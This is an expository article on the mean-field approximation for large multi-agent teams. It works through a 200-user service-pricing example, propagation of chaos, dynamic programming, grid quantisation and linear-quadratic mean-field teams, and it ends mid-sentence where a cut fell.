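# Mean-field approximation of an unobserved aggregate state in large multi-agent systems

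## The problem: acting on an average that nobody can see

The mean-field approximation is a method for making decisions in systems with many interacting agents. The best action for one agent often depends on what all the others are doing on average, such as how many want service right now, but the agent cannot observe that average. The method replaces it with a value computed in advance from a model of the system. This works because the random fluctuations of many independent agents largely cancel, so the average in a large population stays close to its predicted value. Control engineers apply the method to power grids, communication networks and groups of robots, and a closely related theory covers agents that compete.

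Arabneydi and Aghdam (2019), in *Deep Teams*, give an example that is small enough to follow in detail. A company supplies internet, electricity or phone service to 200 users. At each time step a user either has an open request or has none, and a user with an open request cannot make another until the company has served the first. For each user, at each step, the company picks one of three options: service at a flat rate, a 20 percent discount that persuades users to put off their requests, or service bought from another firm at a price that varies with demand. Writing d for the share of users with open requests, the numbers are these:

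| Option | Chance per step of a new request | Chance per step of serving an open request | Price, user without a request | Price, user with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Discount | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.708 | 0.78 |
| Outside supplier | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.3(2 − d) | 0.5(1 + d) |

The share d affects the cost in two ways. First, it changes the outside supplier's price, which is below the flat-rate price for a user with a request only when d is under 0.3. Second, the company pays a penalty of 15 times the squared difference between d and its server's capacity, which it sets one step ahead to a value between 0.3 and 0.8. With a capacity of 0.8, the penalty is 0.15 per step when d is 0.7 and 1.35 when d is 0.5, more than twice the flat-rate price of serving a user.

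A computer that receives data from all 200 users can easily count the open requests. A controller attached to a single user, with no link to the others, can observe only whether that user has a request, even though the right option for the user still depends on d.

### Agents, states and local laws

An agent is anything that chooses an action on the basis of its own information. In the example it is the controller that picks an option for one user; elsewhere it may be a robot or an air conditioner. The agent's local state, written $x_t^i$ for agent $i$ at time $t$, is the condition that belongs to that agent and that it observes: 1 if the user has an open request, 0 if not. The action $u_t^i$ is one of the three options. Individual noise, $w_t^i$, is randomness that strikes each agent independently of the others, such as whether one particular user happens to want service in this step. (A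 common shock, for example a heat wave that switches on every air conditioner in a city, strikes all agents together and needs separate treatment.) The next local state depends on these quantities and possibly on the aggregate $d_t$ as well:

$$x_{t+1}^i = f(x_t^i, u_t^i, d_t, w_t^i).$$

An average is a good summary only if it does not matter which agent is which. Arabneydi and Mahajan (2016), in *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Teams*, call two agents exchangeable if their states, actions and noises have the same dimensions, and if swapping these between the two agents swaps their next states but leaves the rest of the dynamics and the cost unchanged. For models with finitely many states, Arabneydi and Aghdam also require the swap to leave the probabilities of the noises unchanged. The 2016 paper gives the example of a firm that controls air conditioners across a city to relieve the power grid.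 Units of the same type (window or split, for example) and tonnage behave alike, at least to a first approximation, so the firm can sort its units into a few groups and treat the members of each group as exchangeable.

If labels make no difference, the cost of a step can depend only on how many agents are in each state and what they do there. The 200 users have $2^{200}$ joint states, about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, but only 201 possible values of d. Something similar happens when local states are real numbers such as temperatures. Take a quadratic cost that gives weight $a$ to each agent's squared state and weight $b$ to each product of two different agents' states. With $\bar{x}$ for the average state,

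$$a\sum_i x_i^2 + b\sum_{i \neq j} x_i x_j = (a-b)\sum_i x_i^2 + b\,n^2\bar{x}^2.$$

The first term on the right concerns each agent separately, so the agents interact only through $\bar{x}$. Arabneydi and Mahajan prove the general version, which covers several groups and includes the dynamics.

The aggregate state, or deep state, has two forms, and *Reinforcement Learning in Deep Structured Teams* (Arabneydi, Roudneshin and Aghdam, 2020) treats both. For finitely many local states, it is the distribution of agents over those states, $d_t(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}(x_t^i = x)$, which gives the fraction of agents in each state. For real-valued states, it is a weighted average, $\bar{x}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha^i x_t^i$, where the weight $\alpha^i$ measures the influence of agent $i$ and equals 1 for every agent in a plain average. Both forms describe the actual agents at one moment,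 and both are random in a finite population. Here $n$ is the number of agents whose aggregate is unobserved. If there are several such groups, Arabneydi and Aghdam take $n$ to be the size of the smallest, whose average is the least predictable.

A local law is a rule that maps a local state to an action or to probabilities of actions, and all agents in a group share the same law at a given time. For the 200 users, a local law without randomisation assigns one option to every user with a request and one to every user without. With three options and two states, there are nine such laws, compared with $3^{200}$ ways to assign options to users individually.

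Using one rule for the whole group can make it perform worse. Suppose two identical robots stand at the same fork, and one should go left and the other right. A shared rule without randomisation sends both the same way, and if each robot tosses a coin, they succeed only half the time. Arabneydi and Aghdam accept this restriction, partly because people resent unequal treatment, and call strategies that satisfy it fair. They point out that the best fair strategy can differ from the best strategy overall, although the two coincide when the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the aggregate is observed.

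What the agents want to minimise is the expected total cost,

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[C_1 + \beta C_2 + \beta^2 C_3 + \cdots\big],$$

where $C_t$ is the cost of step $t$ averaged over the n agents, and the expectation runs over the initial states and all the noise. What one agent costs in a step depends on its local state, its action and the aggregate. (The company adds the server's costs to this sum.) The discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. At the company's value of 0.8, a cost ten steps from now counts for about a tenth of the same cost today. Problems that end after $T$ steps usually need no discount. All agents minimise the same J, and this makes them a team. In a game, as Mahajan (2024), in *The common-information approach to multiagent teams*, draws the distinction, each agent has a cost of its own and acts strategically.

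### What the agents can observe

Every agent observes its own local state. Under sharing, it also observes the aggregate state. Under partial sharing, it also observes the aggregates of some groups but not others. Under no sharing, it observes only its local state.

Most of the effort of sharing the aggregate goes into producing it, because the aggregate itself is a single number however many users there are. A base station or a cloud server can collect the local states, compute the aggregate and broadcast it, but it has to do so at every step, before the agents act. Neighbouring agents can instead exchange and average their values until they all agree, which needs no central machine but takes repeated rounds of messages. Arabneydi and colleagues judge sharing to be sometimes infeasible, especially when the number of agents is very large. Sharing the aggregate does keep agents from seeing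 one another's local states, a privacy benefit that Arabneydi and Aghdam count in its favour, though a central collector would still see all of them.

Without sharing, agents can act as if the aggregate state equaled its mean-field estimate, the value it would take in an infinite population. Anyone who has the model and the initial probabilities can compute this estimate step by step before the system starts. This mean-field strategy is open loop in the aggregate, because each agent reacts to its own local state but not to differences between the actual aggregate and the precomputed path. The performance gap is the expected cost under this strategy minus the best expected cost attainable with sharing, at the same n. This is a demanding standard because a team that shares has strictly more information.

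### Why a large average is predictable

The first justification for the estimate is the law of large numbers, which applies to independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean. Under the weak law, the probability that the average of n draws misses the mean by more than any fixed positive margin goes to zero as n grows. Under the strong law, the sequence of averages converges to the mean with probability one. This rules out a possibility the weak law leaves open, that the average strays outside the margin infinitely often, though ever more rarely. The weak law is more relevant to a population of fixed size n, but we need the variance to estimate the size of the error at that n, because neither law gives it.

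Suppose each of n users has an open request with probability p, independently of the others. Let $X_i$ be 1 if user $i$ has a request and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p. Since $X_i^2 = X_i$, its variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the number of open requests has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the number by n divides its variance by $n^2$, and the share therefore has

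$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

With p = 0.8, which is also the initial probability in Arabneydi and Aghdam's simulation, the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) come out as follows:

| n | Expected open requests | Standard deviation, in users | Standard deviation of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 1.8 | 0.089 |
| 200 | 160 | 5.7 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 40 | 0.004 |

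As the population grows, the share becomes more predictable, even though the count becomes less predictable in absolute terms. Predicting the share ten times more precisely takes a hundred times as many users. At n = 200, the chance that the share differs from 0.8 by 0.1 or more is below one in a thousand.

Even a perfectly informed team incurs a penalty from these fluctuations. If the capacity is 0.8 and the share has mean 0.8, the expected penalty is 15 times the variance, or 0.12 at n = 20 and 0.012 at n = 200. Observing d would not prevent this penalty, because the share and the capacity are both already fixed when it is applied. The performance gap includes only losses that better-informed agents could have avoided.

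Independence matters a great deal in this calculation. If any two users have covariance c, a measure of how far their requests tend to coincide, the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,c.$$

Suppose the correlation between users is only 0.05, so c = 0.008 when p = 0.8. The standard deviation of the share among 200 users then rises from 0.028 to 0.094, about the same as for 18 independent users. Adding more users cannot reduce it below 0.089.

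### When agents influence one another

Agents that start out independent may not stay independent. If each agent's next state depends on the same random number $d_1$, their states at time 2 are correlated, so the law of large numbers for independent draws no longer applies.

The service company mostly avoids this difficulty because a user's chances of making a request or getting served depend on that user's own state and option, not on d. As long as the options depend only on local states and a fixed timetable, the users stay independent. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) gives an example where the difficulty does arise. Each of many computers is either defended or undefended, and either infected or susceptible. Its chances of moving between these four states depend on the current share of all computers in each state.

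A simplified case shows why the damage can stay small. Suppose that every agent, whatever its current state, is in state 1 at the next step with probability $a + bd$. Given d, the agents' next states are independent, so the covariance between any two of them is the variance of $a + bd$, which is $b^2 p(1-p)/n$. Substituting this for c in the formula above shows that the dependence adds at most $b^2 p(1-p)/n$ to the variance of the next share. The variance is larger than it would be without the dependence, but it still shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

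Probabilists call the general form of this result propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means that states are independent and identically distributed. *Abstract Formulation of Mean-Field Models and Propagation of Chaos* (2025) explains that chaos propagates if any fixed number of agents who start out independent are also independent at every later time in the limit of an infinite population.

The result holds only under certain conditions. In the version Carmona and Laurière state, each agent's next state must depend continuously on its own present state and on the distribution of the population. Without continuity, the result can fail. Suppose all agents switch on when d exceeds 0.8 and switch off otherwise, and the expected share is 0.8. Even with 10,000 agents, the actual share is about as likely to fall on one side of 0.8 as on the other, so a difference of one agent can determine whether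 the entire population switches on or off next, and no estimate computed in advance can predict which.

In the reverse direction, *Propagation of Chaos and Poisson Hypothesis* (2016) proves that if the averages of exchangeable variables converge to a non-random limit, then the variables are asymptotically independent. For exchangeable agents, a predictable aggregate is therefore roughly equivalent to near-independence.

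### Choosing actions over time

An agent with a perfect estimate of the aggregate must still work out what to do, because today's actions change tomorrow's states. The standard method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. For the last step, one finds the lowest-cost action in each possible state and records its cost as the value of that state. For the step before, one picks the action that minimises the immediate cost plus the expected value of the next state, which has already been computed. Repeating this back to the first step gives the best action in every state at every time, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps. When the problem has no last step but later costs are discounted, the same calculation becomes an equation for a single value function, the Bellman equation. Repeated substitution solves it, because each round multiplies the remaining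 error by at most the discount factor β.

A single decision maker who observes the state can apply this directly, but a team cannot, because its members have different information. Mahajan describes an infinite regress in which what the first agent should do depends on what the second knows, which includes the second agent's beliefs about the first, and so on. Improving one agent's rule at a time while holding the others fixed does not solve the problem either. In an example from Arabneydi and Aghdam, two agents each choose a number that is zero or more, and the cost is the larger of the two. If both choose 7, neither can lower the cost alone, even though the best joint choice is zero for both.

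Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis found a way round this, the common-information approach. One imagines a coordinator who has only the information that all agents have in common, and who hands out rules instead of actions. Under sharing, the common information is the aggregate. The coordinator observes d and chooses a local law γ, and each agent applies γ to its own local state. This restores a problem with one decision maker, and dynamic programming applies:

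$$V_t(d) = \min_{\gamma}\Big\{\ell(d,\gamma) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(d_{t+1}) \mid d_t = d, \gamma\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $V_t(d)$ is the lowest expected cost from time t onward and $\ell(d,\gamma)$ is the cost of the current step. Arabneydi and Aghdam prove that the solution is the best fair strategy for any number of agents. No actual coordinator is needed, since every agent can compute the same table.

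For the 200 users alone, the table requires 201 values of d times nine local laws, or 1,809 comparisons per step. The server has six possible capacities and six possible choices of the next one, which raises the total to 65,124, still little work for a computer. But each agent needs the current d to look up its rule. Without sharing, an agent has to look up the rule for the mean-field estimate instead.

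### Where the names come from

"Mean field" is a term from physics. In 1907 Pierre Weiss explained the magnetism of iron by replacing the forces that many neighbours exert on one atomic magnet with a single average field. According to the dissertation *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos*, propagation of chaos also began in physics, with Mark Kac's models of gases, and Henry McKean later extended it to interacting diffusions, which are particles that move at random while affecting one another.

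The term entered decision theory in 2006 and 2007 with mean-field games, which Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions developed in France and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines developed in Canada. The agents in these games are self-interested. Arabneydi and Mahajan introduced the cooperative counterpart, mean-field teams, in a 2014 conference paper.

The two literatures use "mean field" differently. Arabneydi and Mahajan use it for the aggregate state, the actual average over the agents, which is random in any finite population. Writers on games usually use it for the mean-field estimate, the infinite-population limit, which is not random when there are no common shocks.

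Deep structured teams (deep teams) are a later generalisation of mean-field teams in which the agents may interact through several weighted averages at once. "Deep" refers to the number of decision makers, not to a neural network. Arabneydi and Aghdam write that they took inspiration from deep learning, and they compare one of their formulas, which combines binomial distributions by repeated convolution, to the layers of a convolutional network. But their method computes strategies from a known model without training on data.

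## Computing the estimate when each agent has finitely many states

Agents that cannot observe the aggregate need a forecast of it and a local law for each step. The forecast and the best laws depend on each other, but one calculation gives both when there are finitely many local states and actions. It starts from the probabilities of the initial states and computes how each local law would change the population's distribution over states. Dynamic programming then finds the best sequence of laws, which the agents store and apply.

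### Moving the distribution one step forward

Write $m_t(x)$ for the mean-field estimate of the share of agents in state $x$ at time $t$. The first estimate, $m_1$, is the probability distribution of the initial states. Let $\gamma_t(u \mid x)$ be the probability that the local law assigns action $u$ to an agent in state $x$, which is 0 or 1 if the law does not randomise. Let $P(y \mid x, u, m)$ be the probability that such an agent moves to state $y$ when the population has distribution $m$. The next estimate, in the form that Arabneydi and colleagues give, is

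$$m_{t+1}(y) = \sum_x \sum_u m_t(x)\,\gamma_t(u \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, u, m_t).$$

Each term is the share of agents who move from state $x$ to state $y$ after taking action $u$. It equals the share now in $x$, times the fraction of them who take $u$, times the fraction of those who move to $y$. In an infinite population, these fractions equal the corresponding probabilities, so nothing in the formula is random.

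In the service example, one number describes the distribution: the estimated share of users with open requests, p. If every user gets the flat rate, the 1 − p users without a request make one with probability 0.8, and the others keep theirs with probability 0.9. The next share is

$$p' = 0.8(1-p) + 0.9p = 0.8 + 0.1p.$$

The estimate starts at 0.8, rises to 0.88 and then 0.888, and settles at 0.889. If every user gets the discount, $p' = 0.12 + 0.83p$, and the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.784, then to 0.771, and approaches 0.706. If the outside supplier serves everyone, the next share is 0.8 regardless of the current share.

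The coefficient of p determines how long a deviation lasts. Suppose 180 of the 200 users start with open requests instead of the expected 160. After one step, the expected surplus falls from 20 to 2 under the flat rate, to zero under the outside supplier, and to 16.6 under the discount. After five steps under the discount, it is still about 8. An error in the initial distribution fades at the same rates. The actual share keeps deviating from the estimate because individual noise produces new deviations. At the long-run shares, the standard deviation of the actual share among 200 users is 0.022 under the flat rate and 0.032 under the discount.

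A local law can also give different options to users with and without requests. For users without a request, the flat rate and the outside supplier lead to the same chance of a new request, and the outside supplier is cheaper whenever p is above 1/30. This leaves six laws worth considering. The table shows what would happen if the company kept to each one forever. The long-run cost covers the users' prices, the penalty for a mismatch with the server's capacity, and the cost of the capacity, which is 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.12, 0.15 or 0.20 per step for capacities from 0.3 to 0.8. The calculation uses the best constant capacity for each law.

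| Users without a request | Users with a request | Next share | Long-run share | Long-run cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier | Flat rate | 0.8 + 0.1p | 0.889 | 0.93 |
| Outside supplier | Discount | 0.8 + 0.15p | 0.941 | 1.25 |
| Outside supplier | Outside supplier | 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.99 |
| Discount | Flat rate | 0.12 + 0.78p | 0.545 | 0.78 |
| Discount | Discount | 0.12 + 0.83p | 0.706 | 0.91 |
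| Discount | Outside supplier | 0.12 + 0.68p | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The cheapest law pays users to wait if they have no request and uses the fastest supplier if they have one. It costs about a sixth less than using the best single option for everyone, and this difference is the discount.

The recursion can also reveal less obvious effects. *Team Optimal Control of Coupled Subsystems with Mean-Field Sharing* (Arabneydi and Mahajan, 2020), the online version of a 2014 conference paper, considers 100 devices on a power grid, each in state 1 or state 2. Left alone, a device in state 1 stays there with probability 0.25, and a device in state 2 moves to state 1 with probability 0.375. For a fee, a controller can push a device into a chosen state. The push works 80 percent of the time, and otherwise the device behaves as if left alone. A third of the devices start in state 1, and the target share is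 70 percent.

Let $z$ be the estimated share of devices in state 1 and $z'$ its value one step later. If the controllers push the devices in state 2, which is the obvious plan, then $z' = 0.875 - 0.625z$. Because the coefficient of $z$ is negative, the estimate oscillates, going from 0.333 to 0.667, 0.458 and 0.589, and settles at 0.538, well short of the target. If they instead act only on the devices in state 1, to keep them there, then $z' = 0.375 + 0.475z$, and the estimate rises steadily from 0.333 through 0.533 and 0.628 to 0.714.

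### Choosing the sequence of laws

Let $F(m, \gamma)$ be the distribution that the recursion produces from $m$ under the law $\gamma$, and $\ell(m,\gamma)$ the average cost of the current step. The lowest cost from time t onward satisfies

$$\hat V_t(m) = \min_\gamma \big\{ \ell(m, \gamma) + \hat V_{t+1}(F(m,\gamma)) \big\}.$$

This program resembles the one for agents who observe the aggregate, but it has no expectation over the next distribution, because $m$ and $\gamma$ determine that distribution. It also does not depend on the number of agents, so a designer can solve it once and use the result for 200 users or two million.

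A two-step version of the service example is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that the capacity stays at 0.7, that the share starts at 0.8, and that there is no discounting of later costs. The calculation begins with the last step, where only current prices matter. For any share above 0.3, the cheapest law is the outside supplier for users without a request and the flat rate for those with one. The cost of the last step is therefore

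$$\hat V_2(p) = 0.3(1-p)(2-p) + 0.65p + 15(p-0.7)^2.$$

For the first step, the calculation adds the users' prices under each law to the value of the share that results. (The penalty in the first step is 0.15 under every law, so the table leaves it out.)

| Users without a request | Users with a request | Prices in step 1 | Share in step 2 | Cost of step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier | Flat rate | 0.592 | 0.880 | 1.098 | 1.690 |
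| Outside supplier | Discount | 0.696 | 0.920 | 1.350 | 2.046 |
| Outside supplier | Outside supplier | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.742 | 1.534 |
| Discount | Flat rate | 0.662 | 0.744 | 0.609 | 1.271 |
| Discount | Discount | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.694 | 1.460 |
| Discount | Outside supplier | 0.862 | 0.664 | 0.586 | 1.447 |

The best law for the first step applies the discount to users without a request and the flat rate to the others. The law with the lowest immediate prices, in the top row, lets the share rise to 0.88, causing a penalty of 0.486 in the second step. A controller that took the forecast share as given would still choose that law, because one user has almost no effect on the share. The program avoids this mistake by changing the law for all users at once and recomputing the forecast for each law.

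Each controller stores a plan with only four entries. A user with a request gets the flat rate in both steps. A user without one gets the discount in step 1 and the outside supplier in step 2.

The same program can handle randomised laws, but it must then minimise over probabilities instead of a short list. Randomised laws can help when agents should spread out. Bayraktar and Kara (2024), in *Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control*, consider a problem like that of the two robots at the fork. Each agent chooses its next state, 0 or 1, and the cost is the distance between the actual distribution and an even split. If each agent tosses a fair coin, an infinite population splits exactly in half, and with 200 agents the fraction in each state differs from one half by only 0.028 on average.

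The approximation works only if a small error in the estimated distribution has little effect on performance. In an example from Arabneydi and Mahajan, n agents choose among n states and incur a penalty K unless exactly one agent ends up in each. If 10 agents choose at random, they avoid the penalty about once in 2,800 attempts. The even distribution correctly predicts the average share of agents in each state, but it is almost no use for predicting the penalty.

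### Applying the plan without communication

The plan depends only on the transition probabilities, the costs and the initial distribution, not on any agent's private observations. All agents can therefore compute the same plan in advance, as Arabneydi and Aghdam (2020) point out in *A Certainty Equivalence Result in Team-Optimal Control of Mean-Field Coupled Markov Chains*. While the system runs, an agent needs to know only its own state and the current time step. It needs the time step because the law can change from step to step even when the model does not, as in the two-step plan above.

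The agents have to know the initial distribution. *On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes broadcasting it to all of them once, at the start, instead of broadcasting at every step.

Agents can still fail to coordinate if two plans are equally good. Bayraktar and Kara give another example, in which agents choose their next state, 0 or 1. The cost is zero if the population splits evenly or if everyone is in state 0. When the share in state 0 is at most three quarters, the cost is the distance from an even split. Above that, it is the distance from having everyone in state 0. The two optimal laws are to toss a coin and to always choose 0. If half the agents follow one law and half the other, three quarters of the population ends up in state 0, and the cost is 1/4 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.8, these costs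 add up to 1, whereas the total would be zero if all agents followed the same law.

A fixed rule for breaking ties solves the problem. For example, the agents can number the local laws in advance and always choose the lowest-numbered law among those with the lowest cost. Alternatively, a designer can compute the plan once and install it in every controller. Neither method requires the agents to communicate after the start.

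### The exact program when agents observe the aggregate

With sharing, the agents can choose their law according to the actual aggregate $d_t$, which changes randomly. Arabneydi and Mahajan prove that the agents need only its current value. If initial states are drawn independently from one distribution and all agents follow the same laws, every arrangement of the agents consistent with $d_t$ is equally likely, so earlier values of the aggregate give no further information about which agent is in which state. The aggregate is therefore a controlled Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next value depend only on the present value and the present control.

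The control in this chain has to be the local law, not the list of everyone's actions. Arabneydi and Aghdam show this with agents whose states are 0 or 1, where action 1 flips the state and action 0 leaves it unchanged. Suppose one of three agents is in state 1, and only the first agent takes action 1. If the first agent is in state 1, no agents are in state 1 afterwards. If the first agent is in state 0, two agents are in state 1 afterwards. The aggregate and the list of actions are the same in both cases, but the next aggregate differs. A local law removes the ambiguity because it assigns an action to each state.

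The random movement of the aggregate follows from counting. Of the $n\,d_t(x)$ agents in state $x$, each moves to state $y$ independently with the same probability, so the number who do so has a binomial distribution. The total number in state $y$ is the sum over all current states:

$$n\,d_{t+1}(y) = \sum_x B_x, \qquad B_x \sim \text{Binomial}\big(n\,d_t(x),\; P(y \mid x, \gamma_t(x), d_t)\big).$$

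Suppose that 160 of the 200 users have open requests and that everyone gets the flat rate. The next number of open requests is the sum of two binomial counts, one with 160 trials and probability 0.9 and the other with 40 trials and probability 0.8. Its mean is 144 + 32 = 176, or 0.88 of the users, which matches the mean-field estimate, and its standard deviation is 4.6 users. Convolution gives the probability of each total by adding the probabilities of all the pairs of counts that produce it.

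Arabneydi and Aghdam call the result the deep Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. When n = 1, it reduces to the ordinary Chapman–Kolmogorov equation, which gives the later distribution of a single Markov chain by summing over the states it might pass through. As n goes to infinity, the binomial shares concentrate on their means, and the equation becomes the forward recursion for the mean-field estimate.

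The exact program needs much more storage than the approximation. With 200 users and nine local laws, the exact program stores the probability of moving from each of 201 possible shares to each of the same 201 under each law, which takes 363,609 numbers. On a grid of the same size, the mean-field program stores only one next share for each combination of share and law, or 1,809 numbers. With 10,000 users, the exact program stores about 900 million probabilities, while the approximation's grid does not have to grow in proportion to the number of users.

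The number of possible aggregates is less than $(n+1)^{|\mathcal{X}|}$, where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of local states. This bound grows polynomially with the number of agents, which is why Arabneydi and Mahajan could solve their example with 100 devices exactly. But the number of aggregates grows very fast with the number of local states. For 200 agents, it rises from 201 with two states to about 1.4 million with four and about $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ with ten.

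In the two-step example, the exact program and the approximation lead to almost the same decisions. The second step's cost is quadratic in the share, with a coefficient of 15.3, so randomness raises its expected value by 15.3 times the variance of the share. With 200 users, starting from 160 open requests, this adds between 0.005 and 0.012 to the totals in the table and leaves the best law unchanged. An informed team would choose the same first law for any observed share between 0.62 and 0.92, and the chance that 200 users start outside that range is below one in 100,000. With 20 users, the informed team would choose a different first law in about 4 percent of cases.

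Observing the aggregate helps so little here because the best law stays the same over a wide range of shares. An error in the estimate does no harm unless it moves the estimate across a boundary where the best law changes.

### Rounding distributions to a grid

The mean-field program covers every possible distribution, and there are infinitely many of them even with two local states. When the problem is short and the starting distribution is known, a computer can check every distribution that could arise. With six laws, there are at most six distributions in the second step and 36 in the third, but there could be more than 60 million by the eleventh.

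For longer problems, Arabneydi and Aghdam divide the range from 0 to 1 into r equal intervals, where r is the number of quantisation levels, and round each share to the nearest multiple of 1/r. Each rounding changes a share by at most 1/(2r), and they prove that all the roundings together add a loss of order 1/r to the expected cost. Not observing the aggregate adds a loss of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. They therefore recommend at least $\sqrt{n}$ levels, or 15 for 200 agents and 100 for 10,000, so that rounding does not slow the rate at which the total loss shrinks. Their earlier paper, *A Certainty Equivalence Result*, used n levels.

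A grid that satisfies the recommended rate can still be too coarse for a particular problem. In the example with 200 users and 15 levels, suppose that everyone gets the discount. From a share of 0.8, which is 12/15, the recursion gives 0.784. The nearest grid point is again 12/15, so the rounded estimate never moves, even though the unrounded estimate falls to 0.706. A planner using this grid would conclude that giving everyone the discount has no effect on demand.

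The cause is that the share moves slowly under the discount. Each step closes only 17 percent of the distance to 0.706, and once that movement is less than half a grid interval, rounding cancels it. In general, if deviations shrink by a factor s per step, repeated rounding can move the estimate by up to

$$\frac{1}{2r(1-s)}.$$

For the discount, s is 0.83 and the limit is about 2.9/r. With 200 levels, the rounded estimate stops at 0.72, an error of 0.014, which is less than half the standard deviation of the actual share. Keeping the error below 0.01 would take about 300 levels. Under the flat rate, where s is 0.1, 56 levels would be enough.

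Arabneydi and Aghdam propose a strategy that limits the error by rounding less often. The agents update the estimate without rounding and round it only to look up a law. This keeps the forecast accurate, although the table of laws still comes from a program that rounds at every step.

If the local states are continuous, they need their own grid. Bayraktar, Bäuerle and Kara (2022) first discretise individual agents' states and actions in *Finite Approximations for Mean Field Type Multi-Agent Control and Their Near Optimality*. The set of distributions is still continuous, so they then group the distributions too. Finer grids for the local states make this grouping harder, because each additional local state adds a dimension to the space of distributions.

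### Results for the service company

The full service problem has an infinite horizon, discounts later costs by a factor of 0.8, and lets the company adjust its server's capacity. Each change costs 0.5 times its size, and with probability 0.05 a fault leaves the capacity unchanged. Because faults are random, the company cannot fix the whole sequence of laws in advance. Arabneydi and Aghdam treat the server as a separate group with one member, whose state everyone observes. The controllers can then update the estimate of the users' share from the capacities they have seen, without observing any other user.

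For 200 users, they solve the exact program with sharing. For each current share of open requests and capacity, the solution gives the next capacity and the best option for a user with a request and for a user without one. They then simulate the company under this strategy and plot the share and the capacity. The simulation demonstrates the exact solution but does not test the mean-field estimate.

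A separate calculation tests the estimate by comparing the cost without sharing the users' aggregate to the cost with sharing, for different numbers of users. Each user starts with an open request with probability 0.8, and the capacity starts at 0.3. The plot shows the gap between the two costs closing as the number of users grows, in line with the paper's theorem, but the paper does not report the values.

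Two choices in this comparison make the plot harder to interpret. First, the number of grid levels equals the number of users, so the grid becomes finer as the population grows. The gap therefore includes both the loss from not observing the share and the loss from rounding, and the plot does not show them separately. Second, the starting point adds a large cost that no strategy can avoid. With a share of 0.8 and a capacity of 0.3, the penalty in the first step is 3.75, which equals the discounted total of a cost of 0.75 at every step forever. A gap that looks small relative to the total cost could therefore be considerably larger relative to the costs that the company can influence.

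The example also favours the method because the users do not influence one another's states, so for any fixed local law, an error in the share can only persist or shrink. If the transition probabilities depended on the share, the recursion would work the same way, but an error could grow from one step to the next.

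## Computing the estimate when dynamics are linear and costs quadratic

Local states are often real numbers, such as temperatures or power levels, which makes a grid of distributions awkward to use. The agents do not need a grid if the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, because they then interact only through averages, and the best local law multiplies states by fixed numbers called gains. A designer can compute the gains without a forecast, then use them to compute the forecast by multiplication. With finitely many states, by contrast, the forecast and the best laws depend on each other.

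### The model

In *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Teams*, Arabneydi and Mahajan allow several groups of agents. With a single group of n agents, the next state of agent $i$ is

$$x_{t+1}^i = A x_t^i + B u_t^i + D\bar{x}_t + E\bar{u}_t + w_t^i,$$

where $\bar{x}_t$ and $\bar{u}_t$ are the averages of all agents' states and actions, and the noise $w_t^i$ has mean zero. The coefficients D and E measure how strongly the averages affect each agent. The cost of a step is

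$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[Q (x_t^i)^2 + R (u_t^i)^2\big] + P_x \bar{x}_t^2 + P_u \bar{u}_t^2.$$

Q and R penalise each agent's state and action, and $P_x$ and $P_u$ penalise the average state and action. If the problem ends at time T, the last step has no action, and only the state penalties apply. If states and actions are vectors, the coefficients are matrices. All the coefficients may change over time.

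One case is simple enough to solve completely:

$$x_{t+1}^i = x_t^i + u_t^i + w_t^i, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[(x_t^i)^2 + (u_t^i)^2\big] + 4\bar{x}_t^2.$$

The noise has variance $s^2$ and is independent across agents and over time. All means are zero, and the team minimises the long-run average cost per step. Arabneydi and colleagues use almost the same numbers for a power grid, where x is a user's energy consumption and the last term is the cost of buying energy from a utility. Since x can be negative, it is best read as consumption above or below a planned level. Their ten users have unequal weights in the average, whereas here all agents count equally.

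In this example, the cost per step is 5 if every agent has a surplus of 1, but only 1 if half the agents have a surplus of 1 and the other half a deficit of 1, because the average is then zero. The agents should therefore correct a shared surplus more strongly than an individual one, but an agent that sees only its own state cannot tell the two apart.

### Separating the average from the deviations

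Write $\tilde{x}_t^i = x_t^i - \bar{x}_t$ for the deviation of agent $i$ from the average, and $\tilde{u}_t^i = u_t^i - \bar{u}_t$ for the deviation of its action. Averaging the dynamics over all agents gives an equation for the average, and subtracting that from the original equation gives one for the deviations:

$$\bar{x}_{t+1} = (A+D)\bar{x}_t + (B+E)\bar{u}_t + \bar{w}_t, \qquad \tilde{x}_{t+1}^i = A\tilde{x}_t^i + B\tilde{u}_t^i + \tilde{w}_t^i.$$

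The terms with D and E affect every agent equally, so they disappear from the second equation, and an agent's deviation evolves as if there were no other agents.

The cost separates too. Since the deviations add up to zero,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x^i)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\tilde{x}^i)^2 + \bar{x}^2.$$

For example, three rooms at 18, 20 and 25 degrees have an average of 21 and deviations of −3, −1 and 4. The average of the squared temperatures is 449.67, which equals 441 plus the average squared deviation of 8.67. Arabneydi and Mahajan compare this identity to the parallel-axis theorem in mechanics, which splits a body's moment of inertia in the same way. Applying it to states and actions turns the cost of a step into

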